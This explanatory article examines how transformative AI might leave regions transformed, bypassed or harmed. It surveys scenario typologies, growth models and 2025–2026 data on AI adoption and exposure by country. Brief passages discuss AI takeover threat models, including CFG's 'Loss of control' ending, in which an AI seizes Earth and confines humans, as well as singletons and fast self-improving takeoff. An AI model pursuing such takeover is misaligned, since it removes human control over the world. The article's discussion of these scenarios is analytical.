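# Geographically uneven aftermaths of transformative AI

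## What is a regionally uneven AI aftermath?

A regionally uneven AI aftermath is a state of the world in which advanced artificial intelligence (AI) has made some regions far richer and more capable, left others roughly unchanged, and badly damaged others. If these differences last, the result is a patchwork world, in which AI's effect on people depends on where they live.

A few decades from now, one such world might have a coast where robots run the factories, AI systems do most of the medical research, and people commonly live in good health past a hundred. Far inland, farmers would still plant by hand, the clinic would have a chatbot but too few drugs, and incomes would grow by only a percent or two a year. In another country, most people would be worse off than they were before transformative AI, because a war fought with autonomous weapons has wrecked the power grid or because the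 government uses AI to listen to every phone call.

Nobody has observed a regionally uneven AI aftermath, so researchers can only study economic models, the history of earlier technologies and a few years of data on who uses AI. These are easy to misread without some definitions.

### The main terms

Transformative AI is AI that changes economy and society at least as much as the Industrial Revolution did. The term comes from the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, whose *Some Background on Our Views Regarding Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (Karnofsky, 2016) also offers tests that are easier to check. AI would probably qualify if it could do the tasks behind most of the world's full-time jobs, unaided and at about the cost of human workers. It would also qualify if it could replace scientists in developing some other technology that transforms the world, or if AI surveillance or weapons drove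 a change on that scale. The term therefore does not imply that the change is good.

The benchmark is vague. Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone (2019) complained in *The Transformative Potential of Artificial Intelligence* that it is far from obvious what would count as change comparable to the Industrial Revolution. The benchmark also leaves out geography. Industrialisation made a few countries rich long before it reached most others, creating a gap historians call the Great Divergence, so AI could match the Industrial Revolution while transforming only part of the world.

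Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that can do essentially all the work people can do. Superintelligence, a term the philosopher Nick Bostrom popularized, is AI that far exceeds the best humans in nearly every field. Both terms describe what a system can do, whereas "transformative" describes its effect on the world, though usage varies. *Redistributive Policies for the Times of Transformative AI* (2026) reserves "transformative" for AI that could automate all human labour, and cites evidence that today's models already count as AGI because they match people across a wide range of cognitive tasks. The stricter definition of AGI given above is more useful for studying aftermaths, because most people still work for a living even if AGI has arrived in this looser sense.

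Compute is the processing power used to train and run AI, supplied by specialised chips in data centres. A frontier model is one of the most advanced AI models at a given time. Diffusion is the spread of a technology from those who first have it to others, by trade, copying, licensing or theft. Microsoft's *Global AI Diffusion Q1 2026 Trends and Insights* (2026) uses the word more narrowly, for the share of people aged 15 to 64 who used a generative AI product (one that produces text, images or code) during the reporting period. That measure counts a student who asked a chatbot one question the same as an engineer who works through AI all day. An enclave is a small territory that has its own rules or infrastructure and is much richer or more advanced than the area around it.

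### Transformed, bypassed and harmed regions

A transformed region is one that AI has made far richer or more capable. A bypassed region is roughly where it would have been without AI. A harmed region is much worse off than before, whether through war, economic collapse, repression or an AI accident.

A region here is a territory whose people share enough law, infrastructure and access to technology for one description to fit most of them. It can be a country, a bloc, a city or a zone. The signatories of the Pax Silica Declaration, a grouping that the United States launched in 2025 to secure the supply chains behind AI, are one such bloc. They include India, Japan, Norway and the Philippines. On a smaller scale, the World Bank's *World Development Report 2026* describes the Malaysian state of Johor, the fastest-growing data-centre hub in Southeast Asia, where the pace of building has provoked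 a local backlash.

The categories can overlap. A police state could use AI to grow rich and to crush its citizens, and would then be transformed by one measure and harmed by another. "Bypassed" also has more than one meaning. *The Invisibility Hypothesis* (Lechuga López and Lara, 2026) uses it for something harsher than being left alone. The paper sketches three futures for the Global South, its shorthand for regions at a structural disadvantage in the world economy. In the worst, automated economies no longer need the labour of poor countries, and those countries' political leverage collapses. Outsiders may still take land and minerals, with hardly any local participation. A region that loses its markets or its land in this way is worse off than before, so it belongs among the harmed. Lechuga López and Lara argue, without testing the claim, that a milder future is likelier, an intensified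 version of the present in which people outside the elite slowly lose relevance.

The other condition for a patchwork world is that regional differences last, since every technology reaches some places before others. According to the World Bank, the steam engine took about 80 years to reach lower-income countries, electricity 40 and the internet 20, while middle-income countries supplied half of ChatGPT's traffic within six months of its launch. If the benefits of AI spread as fast as chatbots did, regional differences would be short-lived. It is more sensible to call the world a patchwork only if the gaps outlast a generation, though any cut-off is a matter of judgement.

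### Access, income and power

People who say that AI will "widen the gap" may mean any of several things. An access gap is a difference in who can use AI and how good their AI is. An income gap is a difference in what people earn and can buy. A power gap is a difference in who can build AI systems, set their prices, withhold them, or use them to coerce others.

Norway shows how these come apart. In early 2026 nearly half of its working-age population used generative AI, a larger share than in the United States, which came only 21st in Microsoft's *The state of global AI diffusion in 2026* (2026). Norway is also rich, so it has neither an access gap nor an income gap to complain of. But no Norwegian company makes a frontier model. (The United Arab Emirates, which tops the same ranking, is a less clean example, since it trains models of its own.)

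In June 2026, less than two weeks after the American company Anthropic extended its most advanced model, Mythos, to governments and institutions in fifteen partner countries, the US government told it to cut off all foreign access to Mythos and to Fable, the more limited public version. *How Middle Powers Can Survive the AI Race* (Winter-Levy et al., 2026) recounts the episode as a reminder of how far the world depends on Washington's whims. The government later lifted the restriction, but until then a Norwegian firm that had built its work around Fable, for example, would have had to wait.

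The harm from such a cut-off depends on the gap between the best systems and cheap or open alternatives, which Winter-Levy and colleagues call the frontier premium. Losing the best model is only an annoyance if a free one is nearly as good. But they expect the world to split into AI haves and have-nots if progress is fast and the premium is large.

Access to AI also doesn't always raise incomes. An AI tool used by a clinic in Nigeria recommended far too many laboratory tests because it was trained on data from high-income countries and had learned medical norms better suited to them. The World Bank uses this case to show why imported AI often disappoints until someone adapts it, which takes electricity, skills and data in local languages. So a country can close most of the access gap, measured by number of users, and see little change in its income.

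A power gap need not make anyone poorer. The World Bank points out that when a few companies bear the cost of building frontier models, other countries can customise the results without spending billions. But Anton Leicht, a Carnegie fellow, argues in *Anton Leicht on how middle powers avoid losing everything* that once frontier AI becomes a core economic input, its owners will keep pulling ahead and everyone else will remain a customer. If the dominant power then wants land or a military base from a customer country, that country will have little to bargain with. This forecast depends on how much more valuable frontier AI becomes than less advanced models, which nobody yet knows.

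### Falling behind while getting richer

Absolute change compares a region with its own past, while relative change compares it with other regions. When one region grows fast, others can soon fall behind it even as they grow.

Suppose two countries each start with an income of $10,000 per person. One grows at 2 percent a year, an ordinary rate. The other automates most of its economy and grows at 30 percent.

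| Years from start | Income at 2% growth | Income at 30% growth | Slower country's income as a share of the faster one's |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | $10,000 | $10,000 | 100% |
| 5 | $11,041 | $37,129 | 30% |
| 10 | $12,190 | $137,858 | 9% |
| 20 | $14,859 | $1,900,496 | 0.8% |

After ten years, people in the slower country are 22 percent richer than they were, but their income is less than a tenth of their neighbours'. The ratio between the two incomes grows by a factor of 1.30/1.02, or about 1.27, each year, so it doubles in a little under three years. The slower country in the table is bypassed rather than harmed, because its income never falls.

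Thirty percent annual growth is an illustrative figure for scenarios in which AI replaces most human labour, including research. At its fastest, China grew around 10 percent a year for a few decades. Present forecasts for AI are far more modest. *AI risks sparking a new era of divergence* (2025), from the United Nations Development Programme (UNDP), estimates that AI could add about 2 percentage points to annual growth in Asia and the Pacific.

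People disagree about whether a purely relative decline is bad for those who undergo it. Their food, housing and medicine still improve, though slowly. But land, energy and military security go partly to whoever can outbid or outgun the others, and a country with a hundredth of its neighbour's income per head is poorly placed to do either.

### Between countries and within them

Inequality between countries compares national averages. Inequality within a country compares the people who live there. A world average hides both.

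Three regions of equal population might each have an average income of $15,000 before AI. Afterwards, the transformed region averages $300,000, the bypassed one still averages $15,000, and the harmed one has fallen to $5,000. The world average is now about $107,000, seven times what it was, although two people in three live in regions that gained nothing. Regional averages can also hide inequality within a region. If one percent of the people in the transformed region take four-fifths of its income, the other 99 percent average about $61,000, which is four times the old average but only about a fifth of the new one.

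Inequality between countries and inequality within them can move in opposite directions. If a poor country's elite connects to the AI economy and nobody else does, the national average rises, which narrows the gap between countries but widens the gap inside the country. Lechuga López and Lara expect something close to this inside poor countries. In the mechanism they describe, AI systems take over decisions about credit, insurance and contracts, and favour people whose identity, transactions and output a machine can verify. A street trader who deals in cash leaves few such records, gets no loan, and so produces even fewer records the next year, all without losing the job to automation. The hypothesis is untested, but it could apply to many people. UNDP's *The Next Great Divergence* estimates that informal employment accounts for 88 percent of jobs in India and close to 60 percent in Indonesia.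 In such places, AI might transform one part of a city and bypass another.

### Where AI stands in December 2026

According to data cited in *Redistributive Policies for the Times of Transformative AI*, AI systems now carry out complex tasks on their own, and the compute devoted to frontier models doubles every six months. By Karnofsky's measure, the transformation has not happened yet. The World Bank's 2026 review found that firm evidence of AI speeding up economic growth was still scarce.

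The United States and China produce most frontier AI. *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat* (Ahmed, 2026) reports that American companies lead and that Chinese models may fall as much as nine months behind, as US export controls limit China's access to chips and American firms crack down on distillation, the training of a weaker model on a stronger one's outputs. Governments have started to argue over who gets access to frontier models. In June 2026, the G7 group of rich democracies discussed reserving American models for "trusted partners", while China's top diplomat called for a global organisation for AI cooperation (Stan, 2026, *China pitches free AI for the developing world*). *China and the United States Are Running Different AI Races in Africa* (Munga, 2026) argues that Washington is so focused on the frontier that it is missing a second race, over diffusion, in which African developers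 choose models for practical reasons such as price and access.

Preparation is uneven too. According to the World Bank, more than 80 countries had published a national AI strategy by mid-2026, but Rwanda was the only one of the 25 low-income countries to have done so.

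## Why do most AI scenarios give the whole world one outcome?

Countries are very unequally prepared for AI, but most of the famous scenarios about its aftermath don't distinguish between them. They describe humanity as a whole ending up rich, oppressed, obsolete or dead.

### Four well-known sets of scenarios

*Life 3.0*, by the physicist Max Tegmark (2017), describes twelve aftermaths of the race to superintelligence. In some of them AI rules kindly or wipes people out, and in others people ban it or destroy themselves before they build it. *Five Worlds of AI*, a 2023 blog post by the computer scientists Aaronson and Barak, describes AI-Fizzle (AI disappoints), Futurama (a mostly beneficial change like the Industrial Revolution), AI-Dystopia (an equally big but mostly harmful change), Singularia (superhuman AIs look after people) and Paperclipalypse (superhuman AIs kill everyone).

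Two newer sets come from policy institutes. *The future of AI*, by the Centre for Future Generations (CFG), a Brussels think tank, has five scenarios with two endings each. *How Artificial General Intelligence Could Affect the Rise and Fall of Nations* (Pavel, Ke and colleagues, 2025), published by the American research organisation RAND, has eight scenarios. These four sets are an illustrative sample, not a survey of the field.

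| Scenario set | What separates the scenarios | Can regions end differently? |
|---|---|---|
| Tegmark, 12 aftermaths | Whether anyone builds superintelligence, and who or what is in control | In two, the Earth has zones with different ways of life |
| Aaronson and Barak, 5 worlds | How far AI gets, whether civilisation recognisably continues, and whether the result is good | A mixture is possible, but none of the five is one |
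| CFG, 10 endings | How fast AI improves, and how many actors control it | Clearly in three |
| Pavel and colleagues, 8 scenarios | How many actors develop AGI, and which countries gain power | Yes in national power, hardly at all in living conditions |

Tegmark's two exceptions are the libertarian utopia and the benevolent dictator. In the first, machines have some zones to themselves, share others with people, and stay out of the rest, where humans live much as they do now but with more money and better medicine. In the second, a ruling AI runs sectors with different local rules, such as one for the devout and one for lovers of art, and people can move between them. These zones differ by taste, and nobody is stuck in a poor one because they were born there, as people would be in a patchwork world. The zones are also easily lost in summary. In *AI Aftermath Scenarios*, which gives each of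 the twelve scenarios one line, Conn (2017) reduces the libertarian utopia to peaceful coexistence through property rights. Economic geography was not the book's focus. Impett complained in a review, *Prometheus Wired*, that it has more detail about the structure of the Milky Way than about AI's role in global capitalism.

Aaronson and Barak come closer to describing a divided world when they say that the same future could be Futurama to some people and AI-Dystopia to others. They mean mainly that observers would judge it differently, as they already do with modern capitalism, but the point applies equally well to people living in different places. Their format makes a divided world harder to describe. They borrowed it from the computer scientist Russell Impagliazzo, whose five worlds of 1995 matched five mathematical possibilities, only one of which could be true. Aaronson and Barak point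 out that AI's effects aren't mutually exclusive in this way, but they still describe five pure cases.

CFG's most regional ending is "Silicon blackmail", in which American AI firms suspend services across the European Union during a dispute over regulation. Europe struggles to keep its digital infrastructure running while the American economy speeds up. In "Multipolar world", the world splits into three blocs, but restrictions on commercial AI hold back the economy generally, so the blocs differ more in allegiance than in living standards. The sharpest boundary is in "Loss of control", where an AI takes over the Earth and permanently confines humans to a network of comfortable safe zones, together the size of North America.

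Elsewhere in the CFG set, regional gaps open early but later go unmentioned. In the "Take-off" scenario, software companies in poorer regions cannot afford the best AI agents, and the gap between haves and have-nots starts to widen. In the scenario's happier ending, set in 2032, most countries pay a universal basic income and a de facto world government is emerging. CFG does not explain whether or how the poorer regions caught up.

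The RAND scenarios are about geography because they describe which countries gain power. In "Authoritarian Advantage", China spreads its influence through Latin America, Africa and the Middle East with surveillance technology and infrastructure, while the United States suffers unemployment and unrest. In "The New '90s", the United States gets so far ahead that it decides who else may use the best AI. But other countries appear mostly as territory to compete over. Pavel and colleagues did consider another end state, in which the United States and its adversaries both gain power relative to the rest of the world, but they merged it into their other categories because such gains tend to favour one side. That is reasonable for an American strategist, though the omitted end state may be the most important one for a Bolivian or a Kenyan.

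*Ranking the endgames of AI development*, a forum post with a less famous typology, addresses the problem directly. It sorts the state of the world a century or two from now into twelve categories, and sensibly treats a world in which quality of life depends heavily on place as several endgames happening at once. But it then ranks the categories by how the average person fares, and that average can rise sharply while most regions gain nothing.

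### Scenarios that do divide the world

Writers have imagined divided futures in detail, mostly outside the AI debate. The closest to AI is *The Age of Em* (2016), by the economist Robin Hanson. Its "ems" are emulations of scanned human brains that run on computers and do almost all the work. The main divide is between ems and ordinary humans, but the two also live in different places. The ems crowd into a few extremely dense cities, where the economy doubles about every month. Humans live elsewhere and rely mostly on investment returns, and those with no investments, insurance or charity to fall back on could starve.

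In the 1990s, the Global Scenario Group, a team of environmental and development researchers, published "Fortress World", a scenario that doesn't involve superintelligence. In it, elites retreat into protected enclaves as social and environmental crises worsen, and they use force to control the impoverished majority outside.

Climate researchers use a more quantitative set, the five Shared Socioeconomic Pathways, which pair storylines with projections of population, education and income for each country. In the third, called regional rivalry, countries turn inward, invest less in education and technology, and grow slowly. In the fourth, called inequality, a well-educated and internationally connected part of humanity pulls away from people in poor, low-technology economies, both between and within countries. The climate field has an official scenario for something like a patchwork world,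 but the AI field has borrowed the method more than such scenarios. CFG lists the pathways among the models for its methods and credits them as a reminder to consider inequality, yet none of its ten endings is mainly about a lasting gap between rich and poor countries.

### Fast takeoff and the single ruler

The most serious argument for a single outcome starts from the speed of AI progress. Once an AI can do AI research more cheaply than people can, its owner can buy computing time instead of hiring researchers, use the AI to develop a better one, and repeat the process with the improved version. In Tegmark's example, people will keep doing the research themselves if an hour of human-level AI work costs a million dollars, but the loop can start if the cost falls far below a programmer's wage.

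If each round of AI self-improvement needs only new software, it might take hours. The first project to cross the threshold could then be too far ahead to catch before anyone copied it. Bostrom calls such a lead a decisive strategic advantage and says it may produce a singleton, a world order with a single decision-making agency at the top. No region would then have its own AI policy. A superintelligence that cared about people could end poverty everywhere at little cost, and one that didn't would have no reason to spare any country.

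This empirical claim could be true, but each step is open to doubt. Improvements that need new chips take months or years, which gives rivals time to catch up. Tegmark also notes that if several companies had similar AI, competition would push the price of its work down to almost nothing, and none of them would earn the windfall that pays for a takeover. He points out that his own AI takeover scenarios all assume a fast takeoff and a single winner, and he thinks nobody yet knows whether to expect either.

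Even if a singleton arises, conditions need not be the same everywhere. The British Empire ruled Canada and India under one crown, with very different results for the people who lived there. A singleton might keep a heartland rich and neglect everywhere else, or, like CFG's victorious AI, set aside reserves. Communication delays also favour some delegation. A message takes about a tenth of a second to cross the Earth and come back. Tegmark estimates that a small AI doing a billion operations a second would experience that delay as a person experiences four months, so a planetary AI would waste a great deal by managing everything from the centre. The singleton argument covers only the number of rulers, not how they would treat different places, which depends on their goals.

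### Hanson and Yudkowsky on local takeoff

In 2008 Hanson and Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk, argued for weeks on the blog they then shared about whether one project could get far ahead of the rest of the world. In what they called a "local" takeoff, a single project speeds up alone and might go on to rule everyone, which would give the whole world one outcome. In a "global" takeoff, the whole economy speeds up together, which leaves room for regions to end up in different states.

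Yudkowsky argued for the local kind. Human brains are not vastly different from chimpanzee brains, yet humans went to the moon, which suggests that a modest change in a mind's design can enormously change what it can do. A mind that could redesign itself would make such gains repeatedly, much as a nuclear pile goes from quiet to explosive once each fission triggers more than one other. Such a mind would need little trade with the rest of the economy as it improved.

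Hanson replied that such powerful insights are rare. He thought most progress comes from a huge number of small improvements across many firms and countries, and that anyone who tries to do everything alone falls behind those who specialise and trade. Farming and industry both raised the growth rate enormously, but no single village or workshop ended up ruling the world. He expected the gains from the next jump to be shared more widely than they would be if one project took over, though early movers would still do well.

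Yudkowsky and Hanson later drew opposite conclusions from AlphaGo Zero, a Go program made by the company DeepMind. In 2017, after three days of playing against itself, it surpassed the version of AlphaGo that had beaten a world-class player. Yudkowsky took this as a sign that a simple, general design can overtake a large body of human expertise very quickly. Hanson answered that Go has a few fixed rules and requires little knowledge of the world, so the result was weak evidence about AI that must run a business.

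Neither Yudkowsky nor Hanson has won the debate so far. Today's leading models use fairly general designs, as Yudkowsky would have predicted, but they learn from a vast body of human writing, which fits Hanson's view better. The leading developers are also still close together, as Hanson would expect. Ahmed reported that Chinese models may trail American ones by as much as nine months. But Yudkowsky's argument is about what happens after AI can take over its own improvement, so a close race before that point does not refute it. Even if Hanson is right, not every region would necessarily share in the growth. Industrialization was a shared takeoff in his sense, and it still left most of the world behind for a century or more.

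### Extinction and the weight of the future

Extinction would be the same outcome for everyone, so it is natural to treat humanity as a unit in scenarios where extinction is the main danger. To anyone who thinks AI is quite likely to kill everybody, the differences between Lagos and Zürich are secondary.

Extinction is global by definition, but that doesn't establish whether an AI disaster would cause extinction or affect only some countries. Someone who puts the chance of extinction at 20 percent also still has to describe the other 80 percent, in which people survive. Even an outcome classed as "everyone dies" could differ between places. *Ranking the endgames* uses that label for any fall in population of more than 99.9 percent over a century, which, starting from today's population, could leave up to about eight million people alive.

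Another reason to leave out regional detail is that it can seem minor next to humanity's long-term prospects. In *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority* (2013), Bostrom estimated that Earth alone could support at least 10¹⁶ future lives of normal length. Cutting the risk of losing them by a millionth of a percentage point, or 10⁻⁸, would therefore save 10⁸ lives in expectation, a hundred times as many as saving a million people for certain. A catastrophe that ruins one continent for fifty years is tiny by comparison. Researchers who accept this calculation have good reason to sort futures first by whether humanity keeps its long-term prospects.

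Carla Zoe Cremer and Luke Kemp criticised this way of working in *Democratising Risk* (2021). They argued that the study of existential risk is dominated by a "techno-utopian approach", which combines the hope of transcending human limits through technology, the aim of maximising total wellbeing, and the view that the far future matters most. Few people hold all three views, they wrote, yet these views shape what counts as a catastrophe for everyone. Cremer and Kemp wanted researchers to separate the study of human extinction from the study of failing to reach a technological utopia, to pay more attention to how societies become vulnerable, and to let a wider range of people judge which risks matter. On that view, researchers who classify a scenario with a ruined continent as "humanity survives" are making a moral choice on behalf of the people who live there.

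Defenders of the field have a good answer to part of this criticism. Carl Shulman, a researcher on existential risk, argued in 2021 that the death of everyone now alive would be bad enough to justify far more spending on prevention, even without counting future generations. The essayist Scott Alexander made much the same case in 2022. Toby Ord's *The Precipice* (2020) also appealed to duties to past and present generations. Consulting a wider public on priorities has its own drawback, because future people cannot take part.

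These replies succeed in defending concern about extinction, but they give much less support to the habit of assuming one outcome for the whole world. If the case rests on people now alive, a disaster that kills or impoverishes a billion of them in one region also counts for a great deal. The expected-value argument gives weight to permanent outcomes, whether or not they are uniform, so a world locked into rich and wretched regions for a million years would matter enormously on Bostrom's arithmetic. These arguments are therefore about what to value and what to study first, and they give no reason to expect every region to fare alike.

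### One world economy, one question

Economic models of AI often model a single economy. In Open Philanthropy's 2021 report on explosive growth, Tom Davidson asked whether gross world product might grow by 30 percent a year. This choice has a theoretical basis, since a new idea can be used in every factory on Earth without wearing out. Over the long run, the whole world therefore shares technology, and it makes sense to model the world as one economy.

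The theory holds as long as ideas can spread between regions. The economist Michael Kremer, whose 1993 paper on growth since one million BC is a classic of the one-world approach, tested it on regions where they couldn't. Rising seas at the end of the last ice age cut off the Americas, Australia, Tasmania and Flinders Island from the Old World. By 1500, the regions that had had larger populations had more advanced technology, and the people of Flinders Island had died out. No region is that isolated today, but export controls and closed AI models could bring back a weak form of isolation.

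World totals can also hide uneven growth even when ideas spread between countries. If a quarter of the world economy grew by 114 percent in a year and the rest by 2 percent, world output would grow by 30 percent, the same as if every country grew by 30 percent. Treating the world as a single economy is therefore partly a claim about how ideas spread and partly a convenience. Economists can drop this assumption, as Sytsma does in *Decisive Economic Advantage* to model one country outgrowing the rest.

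Forecasters also tend to give the whole world one outcome, with less theory behind it. People who worry about AI often ask one another for a "p(doom)", a single probability of catastrophe. Metaculus' *Which of Scott Aaronson's five AI worlds will come to pass?* (2024) allows only one of the five worlds to win, and its 245 forecasters together gave Futurama about 30 percent and AI-Dystopia 26 percent. *Which AI future will we get?*, a prediction market on the same five worlds, pays out on the closest one if none of them applies.

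A forecaster who expects Futurama in Norway and AI-Dystopia somewhere else cannot express that view in either question. The best defence of these questions is that a forecast is of little use unless somebody can eventually score it, and one question with five answers is much easier to score than fifty questions about fifty countries. That is a fair practical reason, but it has no bearing on what will happen, and the percentages don't show how likely a mixed world is.

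### Too few axes, or the wrong ones?

Scenario writers face a harder version of the same problem, because their readers can only hold a few futures in mind. CFG started from 25 factors and kept nine, each with a yes-or-no answer, which allows 512 combinations. The team threw out those it found inconsistent, implausible or irrelevant to policy, grouped the rest, and capped the set at ten, accepting that some nuanced variations would be lost. Adding geography greatly increases the number of combinations. Five regions that can each be transformed, bypassed or harmed give 243, before counting any differences in how the AI works.

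Scenario sets have to leave things out for practical reasons, but what they leave out reflects who their readers are. Two of CFG's nine factors concern the contest between the United States and China, and none measures how widely the gains from AI spread. One of the factors it dropped was job losses, which it defined as a rise in American unemployment. Pavel and colleagues wrote for American policymakers and tested their scenarios in 26 interviews, mainly with AI experts, and they acknowledge that they may have adopted the interviewees' blind spots. AGI's effect on the US-China rivalry, which they focus on, has had comparatively little rigorous attention, according to *Superpowers and AGI* (2026), from the Washington think tank CNAS. AGI's effect on other countries has probably had no more.

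The climate pathways are a small set of scenarios, but they still include a divided world. They use just two axes, how hard it is to cut emissions and how hard it is to adapt to a changing climate. In the inequality pathway, cutting emissions is fairly easy but adapting is hard, because the connected rich have clean technology and the poor remain exposed. A scenario writer could do the same for AI, with one axis for how capable it becomes and another for how far the gains spread beyond the places that build it, so that a patchwork world would take up a quarter of the chart.

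## How uneven are AI use and exposure today?

Researchers can already measure how far AI spreads beyond the places that build it, at least for chatbots and similar tools. AI companies publish usage figures by country, and economists estimate how much of each country's work AI could do. These data come from 2025 and 2026, before any transformation, so they describe starting positions.

### Who uses AI

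One of the broadest estimates of AI use comes from Microsoft, which adjusts anonymised usage records from its own products for each country's mix of devices and operating systems, internet access and population. According to the Thai news site RYT9 (2026), 28.8 percent of working-age people in the Global North (the wealthy industrial countries) used generative AI in the second quarter of 2026, compared with 16.2 percent in the Global South. In the first half of 2025, the shares were 22.9 and 13.1 percent.

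The gap between the shares of people using AI in the North and South, which Microsoft describes as widening, grew from 9.8 to 12.6 percentage points. The ratio between the two shares barely changed, from 1.75 to 1.78, because both shares grew by about 25%. As a crude extrapolation, at its latest pace of 0.8 percentage points per quarter, the South would reach the North's early-2025 level around the middle of 2028. That would be a lag of a little over three years, decades shorter than the lag for the steam engine.

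Much of the gap seems to come from unequal internet access. About 90 percent of people in the North are online, compared with 66 percent in the South. Dividing Microsoft's figures for early 2026 by those shares gives AI use of about 31 percent among people online in the North and 23 percent in the South, a ratio of only 1.3. The calculation is partly circular, though, because Microsoft uses internet access to build its estimates.

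Better software can also raise AI use where the infrastructure is already in place. The share of South Koreans who use AI grew by 43 percent between June 2025 and early 2026, which Microsoft links to models that handle Korean much better. The share of users also grew by a quarter or more in Laos, Mongolia and Cambodia, from lower bases.

Other measures show much larger gaps. Appel, McCrory and colleagues (2025), in *The Anthropic Economic Index report*, analysed a million conversations with Anthropic's chatbot Claude from August 2025. They divided each country's share of Claude use by its share of the world's working-age population, so a country with 1 percent of that population and 2 percent of the use scores 2. Israel scored highest, at 7. India scored 0.27, and scores rose strongly with national income. The index counts conversations with only one company's product, so it understates AI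 use in countries that prefer ChatGPT or DeepSeek.

The World Bank's 2026 World Development Report, *The Promise of Artificial Intelligence*, includes figures for ChatGPT by income group and a survey of companies in the United States and six developing countries (India, Jordan, Kenya, Mexico, Nigeria and Thailand).

| Measure | Higher figure | Lower figure | Ratio | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
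| Small firms using AI chatbots, 2026 | United States, about 25% | Average of six developing countries, about 20% | 1.3 | World Bank |
| Working-age people using generative AI, mid-2026 | Global North, 28.8% | Global South, 16.2% | 1.8 | RYT9 |
| Claude use relative to population, August 2025 | Singapore, 4.57 | Nigeria, 0.2 | 23 | Appel and colleagues |
| Internet users who had adopted ChatGPT, April 2025 | High-income countries, about 25% | Low-income countries, 0.7% | 36 | World Bank |

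The ratios differ so much partly because they compare different groups of countries. "Global South" includes both Brazil and Burundi, while the low-income group contains only the 25 poorest countries. About 5 percent of internet users in middle-income countries had adopted ChatGPT, a far smaller share than in rich countries but seven or eight times the share in low-income countries.

The survey of firms understates the gap. It covers only registered businesses with at least five workers, but more than half of workers in low-income and lower-middle-income countries are self-employed. The World Bank also found wider gaps for complex uses of AI than for simple ones. A shop that asks a chatbot to write an advertisement counts as an adopter, but it gains much less than one that has rebuilt its stock control around AI.

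People in different countries also use AI differently. Over half of Claude use in India was for coding, compared with about a third worldwide. Appel and colleagues distinguish automation, in which the user hands over a whole task, from augmentation, in which the user learns from Claude or works through the task with it. Even after they adjusted for the mix of tasks, users in countries with lower use per head were more likely to delegate and less likely to collaborate. There is only weak evidence that collaboration is the more mature way to use AI. Worldwide, the share of conversations in which users simply delegated a task rose from 27 to 39 percent in eight months, so users in high-use countries may also be moving towards delegation.

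### How much work AI could do

Exposure is the share of a country's work that AI could do or assist, whether or not anyone there uses it. Murugan, Aguirre and colleagues (2026), in *The Jagged Global Economy*, estimated it for 141 countries. They started from exposure scores for occupations, which researchers at the International Labour Organization had built by asking 1,640 workers how far AI could automate a sample of 2,861 tasks. Experts reviewed the answers, and a model trained on them then scored nearly 30,000 tasks. Murugan and colleagues averaged the resulting scores across each country's workforce:

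national exposure = Σ (workers in an occupation × that occupation's exposure) ÷ all workers

Suppose farming has an exposure of 0.1 and clerical work 0.6. A country with 80 percent farmers and 20 percent clerks would score 0.2, and one with the proportions reversed would score 0.5. Actual scores range from 0.14 in Burundi to 0.37 in Luxembourg, which has an unusually large financial sector. The white-collar share of employment alone accounts for 91 percent of the variation between countries. Office and knowledge work makes up 61 percent of jobs in the United States, 14 percent in India and 5 percent in Mozambique. China is left out for lack of detailed job data.

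High exposure can be good or bad for workers, depending on whether AI helps them or replaces them. The World Bank estimates that generative AI could automate 4.5 percent of jobs in low- and middle-income countries, compared with 14.2 percent in high-income countries, and could assist workers in another 16.2 percent of jobs in the poorer group. So the poorest countries face less risk from today's AI but also stand to gain less from it. Exposure also varies within countries. In 126 of the 138 countries with data, women are more exposed than men, mainly because more of them do office and sales work. India and Pakistan are exceptions because women there more often work on farms.

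A country can also be exposed to AI through its migrants. Tajikistan's own jobs score below average for exposure, but money sent home from Russia equals 37 percent of Tajikistan's GDP, and Russian jobs are highly exposed.

Exposure predicts use fairly well. Murugan and colleagues found that countries scoring 0.10 higher on exposure have 12 times as much Claude use per person and, on Microsoft's measure, a share of AI users that is 19 percentage points higher. But the relationship with Claude use is too steep to be cause and effect. It implies that people in Luxembourg use Claude about 300 times as much as people in Burundi, though Luxembourg's exposure is less than three times as high. Countries with many offices also have more money, better internet and more English speakers, and the exposure score reflects all of these differences. The method also assumes that clerks do the same tasks everywhere,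 even though a clerk in Burundi may not have a computer.

### From exposure to income

*The Global Impact of AI: Mind the Gap* (2025), a working paper by Cerutti and colleagues at the International Monetary Fund (IMF), uses such differences to project countries' gains from AI. The projections come from a model of the world economy in which output, prices and trade adjust across sectors and regions. A country's gain depends on how much of its economy lies in sectors exposed to AI, how prepared it is (in infrastructure, skills and regulation, for example), and whether it can get the necessary data and technology.

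In their results, AI adds more than twice as much to growth in advanced economies as in low-income countries. Better preparation and access narrow the gap but don't close it. A likely reason is that even a well-prepared farming economy has few jobs that today's AI can help with.

The model covers modest productivity gains, not transformative AI. In it, even rich countries gain only a few percent of output over a decade. An economy growing at 30 percent a year would gain that much in about two months.

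The World Bank also expects productivity benefits to be more than twice as large in advanced economies if adoption and the mix of jobs stay as they are. It attributes about two-thirds of the difference to wider adoption there. This gives some reason for hope, because a country can change its rate of adoption faster than its mix of jobs. It is uncertain how much faster, since adoption depends partly on what jobs people do.

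In the most optimistic growth scenario that the World Bank cites, AI raises annual potential growth from 1.2 to 3.6 percent in advanced economies and from 4.1 to 4.9 percent in developing ones. The increase is three times as large in advanced economies, but developing economies still grow faster. Developing economies would take about 56 years to double their output relative to advanced economies, compared with about 25 years at the old rates. Income per person would converge even more slowly, because populations grow faster in developing countries. Moderately useful AI could therefore delay convergence without reversing it.

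UNDP is gloomier and warns that, without deliberate policy, AI may erode the gains of the past half-century, when many poorer countries partly caught up with richer ones. It bases this warning on unequal starting points. In South Asia, for instance, women are up to 40 percent less likely than men to own a smartphone.

### Cheap models and basic phones

The optimists' best argument is that poor countries lack experts more than they lack frontier models. A district with no radiologist gains a lot from software that reads scans passably well, even if it was built elsewhere. Developers can download open models such as Qwen, Llama or DeepSeek and adapt them to local needs. SEA-LION, a family of models for Southeast Asian languages, sometimes outperforms the largest global models in those languages.

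The World Bank is most hopeful about "small AI", its term for tools that work where electricity, internet connections and devices are scarce. Some of these tools run offline on a phone, while others run on distant servers that people reach by text message or voice call. Text and voice access matters because in poor countries far more people own a basic phone than a smartphone.

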